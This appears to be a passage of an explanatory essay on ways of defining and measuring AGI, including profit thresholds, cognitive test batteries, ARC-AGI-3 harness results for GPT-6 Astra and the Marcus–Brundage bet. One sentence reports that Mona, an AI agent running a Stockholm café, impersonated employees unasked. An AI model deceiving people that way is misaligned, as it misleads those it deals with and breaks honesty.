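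The condition, at least as The Information worded it, required the *ability* to generate the profits, so OpenAI would not have had to earn them first. Profit can lag far behind capability. Kahn reports that OpenAI took in $13 billion in revenue in 2025, still burned through $8 billion in cash, and did not expect to break even until 2030. Under a rule based on profits already earned, OpenAI would not have met the definition until well after that, however capable its models became.

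But judging whether a system can earn a given profit requires a forecast, which has to account for competition. Imagine a system that does a billion hours of office work a year and costs $2 an hour to run. If its owner charges $12 an hour, it makes $10 billion a year and reaches $100 billion in ten years. If a rival then releases an equally good system and the price falls to $3, the owner makes $1 billion a year and needs a century to reach the same total, although customers get the same work. A laboratory that gave its system away would never reach the threshold.

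Profit can also come from something much less general than a person. Smartphones and search advertising have each earned well over $100 billion, and nobody considers either one AGI. Unless the definition also required breadth, a single popular AI product could reach that figure.

The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes a term sheet from August 2018 in which OpenAI advised early investors to think of an investment as something like a donation, since it might be hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". If AGI made most goods nearly free, the profits meant to identify it might never appear.

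### An expert panel, and the end of the clause

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement with Microsoft that required an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI, which would benefit from such a declaration, would no longer make the final decision. The decision also became less important to Microsoft, because it would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI.

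Three things would still change if the panel confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI. Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, would lose its exclusive right to offer developers access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft. Microsoft would also lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030.

The companies did not say who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or what AGI meant, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*. Altman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had no shared definition even when they discussed the deal on a podcast. The Decoder also notes that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" a few months earlier.

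On 27 February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement, which Willison quotes, that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. The quoted passage doesn't give the definition, so it is unclear whether the $100 billion condition still applied, or whether the panel would have had to judge the charter's wording, a profit forecast or both.

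Two months later the question lost its importance. On 27 April OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI did not give the amount of the cap in its announcement, but GeekWire, citing The Information, reports that it is $38 billion.

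The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison infers from the phrase about technology progress that the clause no longer applies, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports that the companies removed it. The inference is safe because the main payment that had depended on AGI now has a fixed end date. According to The Information, the immediate reason for the new talks was that OpenAI wanted to sell products through Amazon's cloud service and Microsoft thought this might break their contract.

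The panel has made no publicly known ruling, so the clause provides no known example of experts applying a financial definition of AGI to a real system. By the time OpenAI said in September 2026 that AGI might have arrived, its payments to Microsoft no longer depended on whether it had.

### Smaller sums: a million and a billion

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division, proposed a cheaper test in 2023, in which an AI system has to turn $100,000 into $1 million. Fortune (2023) reports his complaint that the Turing test doesn't show what a system can do or understand, or whether it can plan ahead. In the version that The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test* describes, the money has to come from e-commerce. An agent would presumably need to choose a product, find a supplier, attract customers and change course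 when sales were poor, which is a much wider range of work than most benchmarks cover.

Suleyman meant this to identify "artificial capable intelligence", a stage on the way to AGI, rather than to define AGI itself. He repeated the proposal in January 2026 and specified that the AI must make the money legally (Agarwal, 2026, *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*).

Other people do treat making a million dollars on the internet as a possible sign of AGI. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objects in Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* (2026) that this is "a misguided definition of human-level intelligence". One reason to agree with her, given in Hackaday (2023), is that most people would fail Suleyman's test too.

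Hackaday also suggests that a spreadsheet script for picking mutual funds might do well. With enough time, it would hardly need to pick. At a return of 7% a year, $100,000 grows to $1 million in about 34 years:

$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 1.07} \approx 34$$

Any test of this kind therefore needs a deadline, or a rule such as the one about e-commerce that excludes passive investment.

Supporters of money tests can reply that outcomes are harder to game than exams. A company can train a model for a benchmark, but next year's customers will not pay for a product just because the model has memorised the answers. This advantage explains why a profitable business seems more impressive than another high score.

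However, the reply deals only with memorisation. A system can also make money by deceiving people, and Mona, the agent that ran the café in Stockholm, impersonated employees without anyone asking it to. Suleyman's "legally" rules out fraud, provided that somebody checks. Luck is harder to rule out. A system that stakes everything on a fair bet with a one-in-ten chance of a tenfold return will pass 10% of the time. If a company runs 20 copies, the chance that at least one succeeds is

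$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%$$

and the company can then publicise the winner. New businesses are partly gambles as well, so one success would mean little unless the company also disclosed the failures.

In March 2026 the podcast host Lex Fridman raised the sum to $1 billion when he asked Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, whether an AI system could start a technology company and grow it to that value, and whether this might happen within five to twenty years. "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI," Huang replied. Many headlines left out the question, so Huang seemed to be making a claim about human-level intelligence in general. Kahn points out that few researchers would accept Fridman's definition, since a successful business may not need the full range of human abilities.

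Huang also qualified his claim by noting that Fridman had not said the company must stay that valuable. A company's value depends on what investors expect from it. If one investor pays $10 million for 1% of a new company, the company is worth $1 billion on paper, even if it has never made a sale. Later in the same conversation, Huang put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at "zero percent". The two remarks are consistent if he thought an agent could have one brief commercial success but could not run a complicated company for decades. In that case, his claim was much weaker than the word "AGI" suggests.

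### Economic growth as the sign

Economic growth avoids some of the problems with profit as a measure of AGI. If competition drives down the price of AI work, the company that sells it earns less, but its customers can produce more, and economic output includes their gains. One lucky start-up also makes no visible difference to a national economy. If machines could do most paid work and people used them widely, output should grow much faster than usual.

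AI has already raised American output, though mostly for a reason unrelated to what it can do. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate what the economy would have looked like without the boom in data centres. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was above its earlier trend by an amount equal to 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumed that 75% of this went on imports, which add nothing to American GDP. The rest comes to

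$$0.25 \times 1.3\% \approx 0.3\%$$

which is also about what the full model gives for the effect on GDP, after allowing for the response of interest rates and the rest of the economy. Adding the stock market boom that accompanied the construction, which encourages people to spend more, brings the total to about 0.6%.

These estimates measure the effect of spending on AI and leave out any work that AI does. Construction workers would have earned the same wages even if every new data centre had turned out useless. If the building boom ended and the AI stock gains vanished, growth in the model would be about half a percentage point lower the following year, although no AI system would have become less capable.

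Productivity, the amount people produce per hour of work, would be a better sign. Furman thinks AI has begun to raise it, but calls the evidence "debatable and not large". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve also find that AI's effect has been small so far, and that the recent improvement in productivity probably has causes older than the spread of generative AI.

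This counts against any claim that AI has already transformed the economy, but it is weak evidence about what the best systems can do. Carollo and colleagues did most of their analysis in June 2026, before the latest models came out, and they found that most firms used AI lightly or not at all, which limits how much it could have raised their productivity. Even if an AI system could do most jobs tomorrow, growth statistics would show this only after companies had taken time to test it, reorganise their work and decide what to trust it with.

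## The AGI Score: a battery of human cognitive tests

Psychologists usually assess how well someone's mind works with a battery of short tests covering vocabulary, memory, arithmetic, spatial reasoning and other abilities. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed testing AI systems the same way and adding up the results to give an "AGI Score" between 0% and 100%. This avoids judging a system by one ability, such as telling jokes, proving theorems or making a profit, but someone still has to decide which abilities to include and how much each should count.

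### Ten abilities, ten points each

The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after three psychologists who studied how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Someone who is good at remembering lists of numbers, for example, is usually good at remembering lists of words, so it makes sense to treat both as parts of a broader ability. The theory has three layers, with many narrow abilities at the bottom, a few broad ones such as reasoning and visual processing in the middle, and general intelligence at the top. Nearly all major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow it.

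Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the middle layer into ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total. They tested two OpenAI models.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the "Big Five" personality traits | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra or calculus | 4% | 10% |
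| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule for sorting cards | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a film just shown | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the plot of a story two days later | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil in one minute | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Say what is missing from a picture | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Tell whether two rhythms are the same | 0% | 6% |
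| Speed | Quickly pick the larger of two numbers | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two scores. Newer models would very probably do better. An Epoch AI index that combines a model's benchmark results into one number rose from 126 for GPT-4 to 153 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. But that index can't be converted into an AGI Score, and it doesn't show whether newer models still score zero for memory storage.

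The scoring is also cruder than the percentages make it look, because many points are all or nothing. For example, a system earns four points for not making up facts if its hallucination rate on a set of factual questions is below 5%, and none otherwise.

A score of 100% is supposed to mean matching a well-educated adult, but many well-educated adults would fall short of it. Full marks for pattern puzzles require a result in the top tenth of the population. Full marks for mathematics require competition-level algebra and multivariable calculus, so a good lawyer who hasn't done calculus since school would lose points. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% describes a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list. They don't report any scores for people, so it is unclear whether a typical graduate would get 95% or 75%, and how far GPT-5 was behind that graduate.

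### How an average can hide a failure

The AGI Score is an arithmetic mean, as *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out, so strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Imagine a system that gets 90% of the marks for every ability, and another that gets full marks for nine abilities and none for long-term memory storage. Their scores are

$$\frac{10 \times 90\%}{10} = 90\% \qquad\qquad \frac{9 \times 100\% + 0\%}{10} = 90\%$$

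In an office, the system with 90% in everything would be a capable colleague. The other would do brilliant work all day but forget who the clients were by the next morning, so somebody would have to tell it again.

Hendrycks and colleagues give the same example of a system that scores 90% with no memory storage, which they compare to amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. They also liken the mind to an engine, whose weakest part limits its power. This comparison counts against their own formula, because a broken fuel pump would stop an engine, but the formula deducts only 10 points for missing memory storage.

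One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten results together and takes the tenth root. It gives the even system 90% and the forgetful one zero. But suppose that the forgetful system improves slightly and earns 1% of the marks for memory storage. Its geometric mean becomes

$$\left(1^9 \times 0.01\right)^{1/10} \approx 63\%$$

although it still forgets almost everything. Any single number will mislead in some cases, so the profile is the more useful result.

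The profile depends on whether the system may use aids. Hendrycks and colleagues run the memory storage tests in a new session, without external tools. They describe "capability contortions", in which a system uses one strength to cover for a weakness elsewhere, for instance by rereading a huge transcript because it can't store what it has learned. Their objection to such workarounds is fair if the test is meant to measure what the model can do alone, but less convincing if it is meant to measure whether the system can keep track of a project, since many competent people rely on a diary for that.

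In people, results on reasoning puzzles predict results on other mental tests well, which would be a reason to give the puzzles extra weight. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights because the same relationship might not hold in AI systems. If it did, a much shorter test might be enough.

### What "general" means to psychologists

The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed the *g* factor in 1904 to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. It is a single number for each person that accounts for as much as possible of the differences in scores. "General" here refers to how abilities correlate across a group of people, whereas in AGI it is closer to meaning that a system has many abilities.

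The simplest version is the one-factor model. If $x_{ij}$ is person $i$'s score on test $j$, measured in standard deviations above or below the average, then

$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j\, g_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $g_i$ is the person's general factor, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the test depends on it, and $e_{ij}$ is everything else, such as a special talent for that test or a bad night's sleep. If these other influences are unrelated from one test to the next, the correlation between tests $j$ and $k$ is simply

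$$r_{jk} = \lambda_j \lambda_k$$

Now suppose two tests both have a $\lambda$ of 0.95. Their correlation is about 0.90, so someone who scores two standard deviations above average on one should score about 1.8 above average on the other. If every test had a $\lambda$ this high, a researcher could give whichever was easiest to mark, whether it tested jokes or theorems, and predict the rest fairly well.

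Human abilities are only moderately linked. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, the main factor typically explains 40% to 60% of the differences in people's scores, which corresponds to a $\lambda$ of about 0.7. Two such tests therefore correlate at about 0.5, so a person two standard deviations above average on one should be only about one above average on the other. A single test gives useful evidence about a person's other abilities, but not enough to replace testing them.

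Psychologists also disagree about whether *g* is a real thing in the mind or only a summary of how test scores correlate. Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that each test draws on many small mental processes. Any two tests share some of these, so their scores will correlate even if nobody has a single general ability. This disagreement hardly affects predictions of people's scores, but it matters more for AI, because a machine may combine those processes differently, and then the correlations found in people would be no guide to the machine's scores.

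### Does the pattern hold for AI models?

David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute looked for a similar factor in AI in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. In all 28 pairs of benchmarks with enough data to compare, models that did better on one tended to do better on the other, with an average correlation of 0.82.

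Much of this could simply reflect progress, because models released later are better at almost everything. Similarly, taller children in a primary school read better because they are older. Krakauer therefore also removed the trend over time, and separately compared models released within a few months of one another. The table gives the results for five benchmarks covering general knowledge, arithmetic word problems, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

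| Models | Differences explained by the main factor |
|---|---|
| All 19 with complete data | 90% |
| The same 19, without the time trend | 77% |
| 7 from March 2023 to March 2024 | 92% |
| 7 from April to September 2024 | 77% |

Even without the time trend, the main factor is stronger than it usually is in people. Krakauer cites an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac that found a figure of 66% in a much larger sample of 591 models. So AI models seem to have something like a *g* factor, at least on tests like these.

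The "fall" in the paper's title is less certain, because with only seven models in each period, one or two unusual models could account for much of the drop. Saturation could also have contributed, since the models' average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. Krakauer plausibly explains the fall by saying that in 2023 every company was training larger versions of much the same design, so their models improved at everything together, and that companies then began to specialise. He gives a figure of 64% for late 2024 and 2025, but it comes from four models and four benchmarks, which he says is too little data to test.

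Krakauer also argues that beneath the general factor, gains in one ability come at the expense of others. After he removed the factor, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, and the average was −0.24. Most of that is arithmetic. Suppose a teacher takes each pupil's marks in five subjects and subtracts that pupil's own average. What is left must add up to zero, so a pupil who is above their average in one subject has to be below it in another. If the remainders vary by the same amount in every subject, their average correlation is

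$$-\frac{1}{5 - 1} = -0.25$$

The five benchmarks depend almost equally on the general factor, so removing it is very similar to subtracting an average. A result of −0.24 is therefore about what one would expect even if no ability came at the expense of another. The pairs that stayed positively correlated are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate science, and arithmetic with programming, which suggests that there are narrower groups of skills, as in people.

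With the time trend removed, the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.71, so models' results on one benchmark account for about half of the variation in their results on another ($0.71^2 \approx 0.50$). A mathematics score is therefore a fairly good guide to a programming score. But all five benchmarks are written tests with easily marked answers, and none requires a model to tell a joke, remember what happened last week or run a shop.

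A general factor also can't reveal a weakness that every model shares, because it only explains differences between models. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for memory storage. If every model in a study did the same, the main factor could still account for 90% of the variation in the other scores. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault and Griffiths, 2026) suggests that models might share gaps because some brain functions shape what people do but are hard to infer from behaviour alone. The usual training data therefore carries little trace of these functions, and models learn them poorly. If that is right, good results on written tests are weakest as evidence of abilities that people seldom put into writing.

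### DeepMind's levels and its ten faculties

Google DeepMind has produced two frameworks, both co-written by Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI to Goertzel. The earlier one, *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), sets out "Levels of AGI", which rate a system's performance separately from its breadth.

| Level | Performance on most tasks |
|---|---|
| 0. No AI | – |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
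| 2. Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| 3. Expert | Better than about 90% of skilled adults |
| 4. Exceptional | Better than about 99% of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

"Levels of AGI" rates ChatGPT, as of September 2023, at level 1 among general systems, and suggests that level 2 is the closest match for most earlier ideas of AGI. A system qualifies if it can do the tasks, even if nobody uses it for them. Slow adoption or cautious regulation would therefore not delay its recognition as AGI, whereas they would under a test based on profit.

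The word "skilled" makes the standard much harder to meet. If 5% of adults can program, a system could be better at programming than 95% of all adults and still be worse than every programmer. The word "most" makes the standard easier, because a system could fail completely at some tasks and still reach level 2, just as it could still get a high AGI Score. Morris and colleagues partly address this problem by requiring a general system to be able to learn new skills. But they supply no standard set of tasks, so two people could put the same system at different levels. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also reports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection that the framework treats systems as either narrow or general. They proposed five degrees of generality.

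*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an actual test. It divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions such as planning and self-control, problem solving, and social cognition. The last two are included to test whether a system can use the other faculties together. Each system and a representative sample of adults who had at least finished secondary school would take many private tests of every faculty. The resulting profile would show what percentage of people the system beats on each faculty, with no overall total.

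This fixes two problems with the AGI Score by comparing systems with real people and not letting a strength cancel out a weakness. However, it is still a plan. The paper's example profiles are of imaginary systems, and good tests did not exist for much of the list. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced $200,000 in prizes for new tests of five of the ten abilities: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

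Burnell and colleagues write that a system which lags behind people in even one faculty clearly can't match the generality of human intelligence. If lagging means scoring below the median, most people would fail too. Suppose that every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, roughly what the one-factor model gives for people, and that scores follow a bell curve. The chance that a random person is above the median on all ten is then

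$$\frac{1}{10 + 1} \approx 9\%$$

If the faculties were unrelated, only $0.5^{10}$ of people, or about one in a thousand, would score at or above the median in all ten. So a system with a single below-median result may still be more evenly able than most of the people in the sample. A fairer rule would fail a system only if its worst faculty were further below the median than a typical person's worst faculty, as it would be in a system with total amnesia.

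The two projects also treat tools differently. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and give human participants the same tools. They admit that this can spoil a test, since a system that looks up a historical date hasn't shown that it remembers it. Krakauer worries more about testing a modern model without tools, and compares it to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write anything down. Running each test with and without tools would separate what the model can do alone from what the tools add.

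### Where humour, self-awareness and creativity fit

None of the three frameworks lists humour as an ability. They do include parts of self-awareness and creativity, though often under other names.

| | AGI Score | Levels of AGI | DeepMind's ten faculties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | Not listed; closest is understanding what others believe | Not listed | Not listed; closest is social cognition |
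| Self-awareness | Not listed; closest is not making up facts | Must know when to ask for help; need not be conscious | Metacognition, a faculty of its own |
| Creativity | Mainly quick tests of producing ideas | Included among the tasks of a general system | Deliberately not a faculty |

Burnell and colleagues cover self-awareness most fully. Their list includes metacognition, which involves knowing one's limits and habits, judging how likely an answer is to be right, and noticing one's own mistakes. The tests of knowledge limits described earlier measure much the same abilities. The AGI Score touches on them only through its four points for not making up facts.

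The AGI Score's tests of creativity closely resemble the Alternative Uses Task. Besides listing uses for a pencil, a system has a minute to think of ways to get a reluctant child to school. Each kind of fluency is worth one point, and graders may consider originality as well as quantity. Computers can produce long lists faster than people can, so these points are weak evidence that a system could write a good story.

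Burnell and colleagues leave creativity out because people disagree about what counts as high quality, which makes it hard to test objectively. They also suggest that producing new and good ideas may just be what intelligent behaviour looks like in general. Their list does include some components of creativity, such as knowledge of the world, problem solving and the ability to switch between ways of thinking.

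One could defend the omission of humour in the same way. A thorough battery would test the separate abilities that writing a joke requires, such as predicting what listeners will assume. But having each of these abilities may not be enough to be funny. Researchers could check by giving the same people and AI systems the whole battery and a test in which human judges rate their original jokes. If the profiles of scores on the battery predicted the judges' ratings, a separate test of humour would add little. If some systems did well on the whole battery but their jokes still weren't funny, the battery would be missing something that people have.

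## GPT-6 Astra: the 2026 claim that AGI had arrived

A set of tests can at least show where a system falls short of people. In September 2026, two of the best-known people in the AI industry said that AGI had arrived, but neither named a test or set of tests that could settle the matter.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, presented the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, to reporters on 3 September. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he told them, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*. He left users to decide whether Astra fitted their own idea of AGI, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he called AGI a "blurry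 thing" and thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold.

On 6 September Jensen Huang of Nvidia wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", and credited Astra. In March he had said much the same to a podcast host whose definition of AGI involved a billion-dollar company, but this time he gave no definition. Nvidia had supplied the chips that trained Astra and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He did, which is a good reason to ask for evidence but doesn't make the claim false.

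The AGI Society points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or how much evidence would be enough. The Next Web thinks Brockman was using one of OpenAI's definitions, systems "generally smarter than humans", but that doesn't include a test either. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney asks in Information Age which humans this refers to and what the systems would have to be smarter at. Altman, Brockman's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", although he also thought it was "close, at least".

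### A benchmark made of unexplained games

The evidence most relevant to the claim was Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the nonprofit ARC Prize. Brockman declared the benchmark "saturated" on launch day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI much as Chollet does, as the ability to learn new skills as widely and efficiently as people do.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small turn-based games, all designed by hand. Players get no instructions and must find out by experiment what each action does, what counts as winning and how to get there. In one game, the player must turn a container the right way and then dip it in paint to copy a target pattern. Later levels can add new rules, so it helps to have understood the earlier ones.

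A model's score depends on whether it finishes and how many actions it takes. ARC Prize recorded about 500 members of the public playing, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If the baseline is 60, a model that needs 60 actions has learned the level as efficiently as a typical successful player, while one that needs 600 has relied much more on trial and error.

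This baseline is strict because it leaves out everyone who failed to complete the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from records of play that the average human tester scored 48%. A system could therefore score well below 100% and still learn these games better than most people.

In spring 2026 the leading models could hardly play the games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. In the paint game, Opus had found by its sixth move that one action turned the container and another dipped it, but it never combined the two facts into a plan. In another game, it won the first level in 37 actions despite misunderstanding what clicking did, then failed the second level, where the mistake mattered. GPT-5.5 treated one unfamiliar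 game as if it were the arcade game *Breakout*.

When the benchmark came out, Chollet said that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Scores then rose from 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July to either 62.7% or 99.9% for Astra in September, depending on the harness. Astra took notes in a shorthand it made up as it played, recording details such as the turn, its position and which way it was facing. In the higher-scoring harness, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

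### Two harnesses, two scores

ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. After each action, it discards the model's private reasoning, so a model such as Astra must rely on whatever notes it chose to keep. According to OpenAI, the harness also drops the oldest part of the record once the record exceeds 175,000 characters. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps the private reasoning from one action to the next and condenses a long record into a summary.

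ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six settings for reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

More reasoning effort usually helped Astra in the standard harness but made little difference in the adapter, where it scored 96.7% even with effort set to "none". It presumably had little private reasoning to keep at that setting, so much of the gain may have come from a better record of earlier events in the game.

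Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the published launch announcement gave a higher score than the 98.6% in a draft OpenAI had sent to journalists. Both figures match runs in the table at different settings, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the best of the six. The choice hardly matters here because all six scores are above 96%, but picking the best run can make a model look much better when results vary more.

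A more misleading comparison set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says the site made this comparison itself, and gives the like-for-like figures as 62.7% and 7.8%. But the adapter can't explain the whole improvement. When OpenAI gave Sol similar settings in July, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, still far below Astra's 99.9%, although Astra's score came from a different set of games.

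Live Science describes the adapter as inaccessible to rival developers, whereas The Next Web says it uses documented features that any developer can call. Both are partly right, because anyone can use these features with OpenAI's models, but a rival's model needs its own equivalent. The Next Web adds that Nvidia built a harness in which Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level.

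The 99.9% score seems the fairer measure of whether Astra learns as efficiently as a person, because the human testers kept their thoughts from one move to the next. The standard harness is better for comparing models, and Astra's lower score there suggests that it was not very good at deciding for itself what to remember. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, which Astra did not do. But that requirement is severe, since Astra's 62.7% is already higher than OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester, who could remember everything.

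By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. ARC Prize doesn't give the harness for each score. The same list gives GPT-6 99.95%, which fits the adapter rather than the standard harness, so the November scores probably come from similar setups. If so, they don't show whether any model can yet solve the games under the stricter conditions.

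### Why a perfect score is not proof

ARC Prize warned before Astra existed that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not prove that a system was AGI, and it repeated the warning when Astra nearly saturated the benchmark. Its main reason is that in the games, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and every level has a definite goal that the player can reach. The AI manager of the café in Stockholm had to deal with suppliers, police and staff, who could respond differently to the same action. It also had no definite goal or clear signal that it had succeeded.

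The ARC series is designed to find things that people can do and AI can't, so a high score on one of its tests shows only that AI has closed that particular gap. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a system adapts to new problems, which is one part of AGI. He was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

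Astra's results on other tests were uneven, and its leap on ARC-AGI-3 did not come with a similar leap in everything else. OpenAI reported almost perfect scores on FrontierMath but only 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests software engineering and system administration, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests business tasks that involve several applications. The AutomationBench score weakens the claim that Astra is AGI if AGI is defined by economically valuable work, though it would be more informative with a human score for comparison. In independent tests by Artificial Analysis, Astra matched its predecessor on a broad index but scored lower on a benchmark of workplace tasks.

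The AGI Society compared Astra with a much longer list of proposed tests. It had no results for Astra on Turing's game or the original Lovelace Test, and could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. It also reported that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on other proposed aspects of general intelligence. A claim of *general* intelligence needs evidence from more than the areas OpenAI chose to measure, although these gaps are not evidence against Brockman and Huang's claim.

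### The Marcus–Brundage bet

The AGI Society's list also includes ten tasks that Marcus cited in his reply to Huang. They come from a bet he made on 30 December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage agreed in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* that success at eight of the ten would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. On those stakes, the bet favours Brundage only if his chance of winning, $p$, satisfies

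$$2{,}000\,p > 20{,}000\,(1 - p), \quad\text{so}\quad p > \tfrac{10}{11} \approx 91\%$$

He risks less than this suggests, because both men have promised to donate their sums whoever wins, so the result mainly affects who chooses the charities.

Judges whom both men accept will decide the bet, and may take months to do so. They will consider whether each task is technically feasible with roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, even if no company has attempted it. Developers may adapt a system somewhat to a task, but ten completely separate systems would not count. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet would not depend on progress in robotics.

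### How the ten tasks stand

The judges have not ruled, and the marks in the table are a provisional reading of the public evidence as of December 2026. "Arguable" means there is relevant evidence of success, but reasonable judges could disagree about it. "Not shown" means the evidence is indirect or missing, which doesn't show that AI can't do the task.

| Family | Task | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | Not shown |
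| Language | Read new novels and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Arguable |
| Language | Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions | Arguable |
| Language | Write books, fiction and non-fiction, of Pulitzer Prize quality | Not shown |
| Language | Write screenplays of Oscar quality | Not shown |
| Mathematics and science | Make paradigm-shifting discoveries of Nobel Prize quality | Arguable |
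| Mathematics and science | Translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check | Met |
| Professional work | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Not shown |
| Professional work | Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Arguable |
| None of these | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Arguable |

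**Films and novels.** GPT-5 earned four out of ten points in 2025 on the AGI Score's tests of working memory, which include questions about a film just shown. Newer models may do much better, but the film task also requires knowing when to laugh. In 2026, models were still poor at predicting which card players of *Cards Against Humanity* would find funniest. The case is better for novels, because GPT-5 already earned full marks for reading and writing. But the bet requires reliable answers about whole books, and Artificial Analysis found that Astra was worse than its predecessor at reasoning over long documents.

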